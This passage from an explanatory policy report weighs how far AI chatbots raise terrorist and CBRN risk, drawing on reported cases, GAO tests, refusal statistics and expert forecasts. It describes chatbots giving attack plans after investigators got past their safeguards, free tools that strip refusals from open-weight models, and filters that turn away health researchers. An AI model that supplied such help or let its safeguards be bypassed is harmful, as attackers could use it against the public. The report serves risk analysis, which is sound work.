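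Getting accurate answers from a chatbot also falls well short of being able to carry out an attack. *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted by The Star, draws on more than a dozen chatbot conversations about biological attacks that specialists shared with the Times. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company had hired to test its chatbot, said it answered questions he had not thought to ask. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice in some conversations could help skilled biologists refine an attack, because their main difficulty is often turning a virus into a weapon. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist, doubted that an amateur could follow such advice, and compared making a virus to taking a Swiss watch apart and putting it back together. But he too worried about experienced users. The companies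 replied that the conversations lacked the detail someone would need to cause harm.

The Gujarat ricin case is the clearest known attempt in which AI played some part. Early accounts of the arrest did not mention AI, but a lead investigator later told The New York Times that the doctor had sought advice on his preparations from ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search. OpenAI said that, judging by public reports, he had looked for information already available online. As a physician with a source of raw material, he came closer to a capable attempt than most people who ask a chatbot about such weapons. No public evidence indicates that a chatbot suggested ricin to him, or that its advice got him further than the earlier plotters in Britain and Cologne, who did not have that advice.

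The five biological cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 are harder to classify. They involved working scientists, several with state support, who used Claude for research that could lead to medicines or weapons. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm.

| Subject of the research | Help from Claude | Effect of safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A mosquito-borne virus | Editing of research papers | Blocked the original grant application, but not the later editing |
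| Bird flu in mammals | Study planning, data analysis and writing over several weeks | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| Relatives of the smallpox virus | A complete grant application, in about an hour | None |
| Venom toxins | A database and design software | Little |
| Redesigned toxins | Computer design work and progress reports | Little |

Anthropic's safeguards stopped only part of the work in these cases before the company banned the accounts, although headlines presented the cases as blocked. In the bird flu case, where the possible consequences were worst, Anthropic judged that the researcher had received mostly clerical help. The toxin work continued largely unhindered because Anthropic had designed its biology filter to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, not to stop experts from studying new molecules.

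The cases support the view that trained people gain more from AI than beginners do. They are weak evidence about terrorism because these scientists had institutional support and no known wish to attack anyone. A separate search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat that Claude has made worse.

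### The comparison with other weapons

In spring 2026 investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, reports that each chatbot produced a feasible attack plan in under 12 hours. Two plans were for mass-casualty bombings and two for attacks on the electricity grid. The investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The information was not new, but GAO says the chatbots assembled it in hours rather than the weeks or months it would otherwise have taken.

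GAO estimated the time saved because it had no control group using a search engine for comparison. Its staff are professional investigators, and it cautions that other users might take more or less time. No one built or carried out what the plans described. Still, a sound plan brings a gunman much closer to an attack than it brings someone who wants to spread a disease.

A larger test had a similar result. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, gave 27 models almost 2,500 prompts based on real terrorist uses. About a third of all responses were usable and went beyond what a web search easily finds. The models refused outright 57 percent of the time, so roughly three-quarters of the remaining responses gave this kind of help.

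AI's effect is clearest in cyberattacks. Anthropic reports that lone criminals using AI now run multi-victim campaigns that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. In one intrusion, attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Unlike someone building a CBRN weapon, a cyberattacker needs no materials, learns at once whether a step has worked, and can easily try again after a failure.

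CBRN weapons could therefore become easier to make and still be the worse choice for terrorists. In the invented example used earlier, raising the CBRN attack's chance of success from 2 to 6 percent would give it 12 expected deaths per attempt, twice as many as one conventional attack. But the same money and time would still be enough for up to five conventional attacks, with up to 30 expected deaths. AI help with bombs, drones or avoiding the police would widen that gap.

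The known cases fit this reasoning. Some of Juelich's interviewees were open to using mass-casualty weapons, yet the factions used AI for the weapons they already had. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that extremists will exploit AI opportunistically as it spreads through everyday software, with results that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

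But the calculation assumes that an attacker wants the most deaths for the effort, whether in one attack or many. A group might instead care only about killing at least 100 people in one attack. A conventional attack that kills 12 would then be worth nothing to it, however cheap, and a rise from 2 to 6 percent would triple its chance of getting what it wants. Al-Qaeda's leaders reasoned somewhat like this when they cancelled a chemical attack on the New York subway because they considered it too small.

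A group that wants to kill thousands of people still has conventional options, since hijacked airliners killed nearly 3,000. For an attacker who wants millions of deaths, however, guns, bombs and better drones are no substitute for a transmissible pathogen. The argument that terrorists will prefer conventional weapons to CBRN weapons is therefore strong for the great majority of them, but weak for the few who want a catastrophe. AI's help with conventional weapons could also raise the total number of deaths, even if CBRN weapons remain unattractive.

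### Who gets help

Safeguards on companies' chatbots limit the help that users can get, but they sometimes fail. They refused many of the Yemeni engineers' requests. They also reacted in all of GAO's tests, though GAO's investigators got past them on all four services. Former Boko Haram members described refusals as manageable, but they were using models from 2024 and 2025, and Juelich did not test whether the group could manage refusals from the latest models.

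Refusals alone are weak protection against someone persistent. If a filter stopped 95 percent of dangerous requests, and each try were independent, a person who tried 20 times would have a 64 percent chance of getting at least one answer. If the company closed the account after three tries, the chance would fall to 14 percent. Monitoring and bans can matter more than a slightly better filter, but only if banned users cannot easily return. The operators behind Anthropic's first biological case regained access within days.

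Stricter filters also turn away people with good reasons to ask. According to The Decoder, the Journal reported that OpenAI executives had told staff that models should not refuse too often, for fear of blocking health researchers, and that the company lowered GPT-5's risk rating in autumn 2025. Anthropic concludes from its toxin cases that filters cannot reliably detect the intentions behind advanced research. It wants to reserve the most powerful biological capabilities for users whose identity and institution it has checked. That would suit most university scientists, but it would not have stopped an insider like Bruce Ivins, who had excellent credentials.

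None of this applies to open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. The developer cannot see what users ask, close their accounts or recall the model. Tech Against Terrorism notes that users can remove an open model's built-in refusals with free tools. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are some months behind the strongest closed ones in general ability. If a closed model became able to guide a novice to a weapon, its safeguards might therefore keep that help from novices for months rather than years.

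The delay could be longer for dangerous biology, because a model can be good at programming and still lack specialised knowledge. Pearl, a journalist, guesses that an uncensored equivalent of this year's most worrying models might be two years away. Running a very large model also takes expensive hardware, though an organised group could rent or buy it.

Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one, may shorten the delay. Anthropic says that operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba collected more than 151 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose between May and July 2026. In Anthropic's research, distilled models could gain dangerous biological and cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects. The original model's safeguards do not carry over. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, which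 gives it a reason to stress this danger, but the technique is well established.

### Use that nobody reports

The public learned of Boko Haram's training sessions in July 2026, at least two years after the first ones, and only because former members talked to a researcher. Other groups may have held similar sessions that no defector has described. Use of private models is even harder to detect. In one of Anthropic's Chinese cases, a military researcher ran a model on an internal network alongside Claude, and Anthropic could see only what went through its own service.

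Companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical ones. It withholds the institutions, countries and agents in the biological cases, so outsiders cannot check its judgment that the help was limited. It says that, to its knowledge, no other private company has published evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons development. The public learned of the ChatGPT requests from a newspaper that had spoken to current and former employees of AI companies. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but that number depends on how hard the company looked as well as how much misuse occurred.

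Some records may exaggerate AI's role. Police now search suspects' chatbot histories, and journalists are more likely to report a plot that involved ChatGPT than one that involved a library book. As chatbots become more common, more attackers will have used one for something, just as most have used a search engine. Investigators have rarely published what the attacker asked, what the model answered and which part of the plot depended on the answer, all of which are needed to judge whether AI made a difference.

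## Forecasts of how much AI raises the risk

Past misuse cannot show how much AI has changed the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. The only published figures come from asking people to estimate it.

### Predicting the laboratory trial

Before the results of Active Site's laboratory trial were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that most overestimated both the novices and the AI models.

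| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Median prediction of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' predictions fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists expected AI to raise the success rate by only a third, while the superforecasters expected it to double. So the virologists' main mistake was overestimating what a beginner can do in eight weeks, with or without AI, perhaps because people who have practised a skill for years forget how hard it was to learn. The groups were small, though, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

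Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in an earlier forecasting tournament also gave lower estimates than specialists for most catastrophic biological risks. The superforecasters' better predictions of the trial's results are a modest reason to give their lower estimates more weight. But predicting how students will do in a laboratory is very different from predicting how often someone will cause an epidemic.

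### From laboratory skill to outbreaks

The same 77 people estimated the chance that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate was 0.3 percent. A quarter of them said 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter said 1 percent or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

Sixty-five of them answered again after learning the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The group's median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. The 15 people who had best predicted the results went from 0.18 to 0.10 percent.

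Parry and colleagues also asked respondents to imagine a repeat of the trial with newer models, in which 25 percent of the AI group completed the core tasks, against 5 percent of the internet group. Under that assumption, the median forecast for the chance of a large outbreak rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. If half the participants succeeded, it rose to 1.3 percent.

These answers lie almost on a straight line:

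annual risk in percent ≈ 0.2 + 0.02 × *s*

where *s* is the percentage of people with AI who complete the tasks. The formula gives 0.3 for a success rate of 5 percent, 0.7 for 25 percent and 1.2 for 50 percent. If it roughly captures what the respondents believed, about two-thirds of the risk at a 5 percent success rate has nothing to do with novices' laboratory skills. That part would come from sources such as accidents, states and trained attackers. This would also explain why the disappointing trial changed the outbreak forecasts so little.

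However, a conditional forecast does not isolate AI's effect. If a quarter of novices succeeded with AI, that would also suggest that models had become more useful to trained people, and respondents may have taken that into account when forecasting.

The respondents also did not expect a fivefold gain soon. After seeing the results, they predicted that 7 percent of the AI group would succeed if the study were repeated with 2026 models, and 11 percent if it were repeated in 2030. At 11 percent, the formula gives an annual risk of about 0.42 percent, well below 0.7 percent.

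### The expected deaths

An increase from 0.3 to 0.7 percent is 0.4 percentage points. Multiplied by 100,000 deaths, that is 400 expected deaths a year. The increase amounts to one additional outbreak every 250 years on average, with at least 100,000 deaths each time, rather than 400 deaths every year.

| Forecast | Annual chance | Expected deaths a year, at 100,000 per outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile, before the trial results | 0.005% | 5 |
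| Median after the results | 0.2% | 200 |
| Median before the results | 0.3% | 300 |
| Median if AI gives a fivefold gain | 0.7% | 700 |
| Upper quartile, before the trial results | 1% | 1,000 |

Terrorists killed 5,582 people worldwide in 2025, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global terrorism falls to a decade low but Western fatalities surge* (2026). The additional 400 expected deaths are about 7 percent of that total, but 25 times the yearly average of about 16 deaths from CBRN agents since 1990 in the Maryland database.

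The comparison also depends on the size of the outbreaks. If they killed 1.4 million people on average, the extra expected deaths per year would equal all the terrorism deaths of 2025. If they were as deadly as the 1918 influenza, there would be at least 200,000 extra expected deaths a year. A small chance of a very large epidemic could therefore add more expected deaths than terrorists now cause with guns and bombs, even if very few terrorists ever try to start one.

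The definition behind the figure of 400 includes accidental releases as well as terrorism. If accidents and state programmes accounted for half of the extra risk, terrorists would cause only 200 of the 400 expected deaths. The definition also includes outbreaks that do $1 trillion in damage but kill far fewer than 100,000 people, so 400 is a minimum only for outbreaks that meet the death threshold.

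### A test that models passed early

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters similar questions, this time counting only epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert again put the annual risk at 0.3 percent, and at 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the exam on troubleshooting laboratory work. Most participants thought this would not happen until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025.

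Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the risk had already risen fivefold, adding at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. Yet the median estimate in the survey about the Active Site trial, months after o3 matched the virologists, was still 0.3 percent. This was a different panel, which may explain part of the difference. The experts had probably also treated a high score as a sign that AI could guide people through real laboratory work, and it turned out to be a weaker sign than they assumed.

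Another pair of answers looks inconsistent. The median expert put the risk at 1.5 percent if AI passed the exam, but at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The figures are close enough that their order may be chance, but the second should be much higher, because enabling large numbers of untrained people to make a virus is surely more dangerous than answering questions about one.

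The experts were more optimistic about safeguards. In the influenza scenario, their estimate of the risk fell from 1.25 to 0.4 percent if two measures were in place, which removes about nine-tenths of the increase. The first is keeping the strongest models closed and protecting them against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. The second is for major economies to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Neither measure is fully in place. The best open-weight models are only some months behind the closed ones, and the new American screening policy binds only recipients of federal research money.

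Forecasters in one survey underestimated how soon models would answer expert questions, while those in the other overestimated what beginners could do with the answers. Because these errors run in opposite directions, it is unclear whether correcting for them would raise or lower the outbreak forecasts.

### What AI experts expect by 2030

A much larger survey produced far higher estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 Delphi study of 272 AI experts, who answered anonymously over several rounds and could revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. The experts put the chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 at 21 percent if organisations and governments took no additional measures against AI risks, and at 12 percent if they took pragmatic, cost-effective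 measures. About 27 percent of participants chose this category as one of their three main concerns, more than chose any other.

A 21 percent chance over five years is about 4.6 percent a year if spread evenly, some 15 times the 0.3 percent median for a large outbreak. Much of the gap comes from the question's broad definition of a catastrophe. The category includes cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and high explosives as well as CBRN weapons, and a loss of $100 billion counts even if nobody dies. The published figure does not separate the CBRN share.

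The method may also have raised the estimates. Saeri and colleagues report averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians. Participants also divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A participant who had no idea and divided it evenly would put 20 percent on catastrophe, which is close to the average answer. Saeri and colleagues say that the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The study is better evidence of how AI experts rank the risks, with weapons and cyberattacks among their greatest concerns, than of a one-in-five chance of catastrophe.

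### Predictions about the first major attack

Most of these forecasts concern disasters so large that they may not happen for centuries, if ever. In an October 2026 paper for the Belfer Center, Stephen Casper and colleagues made nine falsifiable predictions about a smaller and more likely event, the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack. They count an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The death threshold in the outbreak surveys is 2,000 times higher.

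Casper told the Harvard Gazette that he thinks a major attack is most likely to be biological, chemical or cyber, the three areas that developers and government institutes now test (Pazzanese, 2026, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*). He also thinks it will probably involve an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards.

Casper's expectation about the type of attack could help settle the dispute over CBRN weapons, but only if analysts separate the three types. A billion-dollar cyberattack would fit it, yet be almost no evidence of whether AI makes disease or poison more attractive to terrorists. Sceptics would also expect cyberattacks to come first, because these need no materials and are easy to retry.

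Sceptics predict that AI will do the most harm through conventional weapons, a possibility that Casper's three categories leave out. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* points to terrorists' preference for cheap, reliable technology. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to treat conventional threats as similar in importance to CBRN threats. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that Boko Haram has made AI part of its combat and day-to-day operations, but the weapons the group is known to have worked on with AI are conventional.

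The expectation about models is mainly a test of safeguards. It would be proved wrong if attackers got decisive help from a well-protected closed model. If they used an open-weight model instead, stricter filters on companies' own services would not have stopped them. Neither result would show whether the attackers could have managed without AI.

To distinguish the positions, a prediction has to specify the weapon, the attackers' skills and what AI contributed.

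| First attack with more than 50 deaths in which AI made a real difference | Position it would support |
|---|---|
| Bombing or shooting | AI mostly strengthens the weapons terrorists already prefer |
| Chemical or biological attack by trained people | AI helps those who already have skills and materials |
| Chemical or biological attack by novices | AI can supply the missing expertise |

A single bombing would be weak evidence, because both sides expect most attacks to remain conventional. Sceptics consider a mass-casualty biological attack by novices very unlikely, so even one would be much stronger evidence.

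### How much weight the numbers can bear

Forecasters get almost no feedback on events this rare. If the true annual risk of a large outbreak is 0.3 percent, there is a 91 percent chance of 30 years without one. That chance is still 81 percent if the annual risk is 0.7 percent, and 64 percent if it is 1.5 percent, so three decades without an outbreak would barely show which forecast was right. The superforecasters in the 2025 study qualified through geopolitical forecasting tournaments, and skill at those questions may not extend to telling a one-in-300 chance from a one-in-3,000 chance.

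Parry and colleagues' respondents agreed more closely about outbreak risk after seeing the trial results and one another's forecasts. The results were new evidence, but people also tend to move towards an average once they know it, so the narrower range does not necessarily mean the median is more accurate.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes breaking a scenario into steps and asking experts how much each step would change if a model could solve progressively harder tasks. It also uses language models as simulated experts. Estimating each step separately would show where people disagree, for example over laboratory skill or the number of attempts. But the experts would still have to infer practical ability from test tasks, which was also the problem with the virology exam.

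Kempkey and colleagues judge it "likely or probable" that more conflicts outside the great powers would increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, partly because AI skills would spread. They add that the true effect could be smaller or significantly larger, particularly for biological attacks. This wording is less likely to mislead than a precise probability, but it is of little help to a government deciding how much to spend.

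The forecasts also cover only the events in the survey questions. Carpenter and colleagues point out that analysts can assign probabilities only to events they have thought of, and have not anticipated many of the risks from advanced AI. The outbreak surveys leave out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as smaller biological attacks. AI could make these kinds of attacks more common without changing the forecasts.

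All three surveys also predate GPT-6 and Claude Mythos 5. Within months, a repeat of Active Site's trial with current models could test the forecast of a 7 percent success rate. If 20 percent of the AI group succeeded, the forecasters' answers would imply an annual outbreak risk of about 0.6 percent.

Rough estimates can still inform decisions that do not depend on the exact figure. A measure that cut the annual chance of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths by 0.1 percentage points would save an average of at least 100 lives a year. That calculation depends less on whether the true risk is 0.3 or 1 percent than on whether the measure would achieve the reduction.
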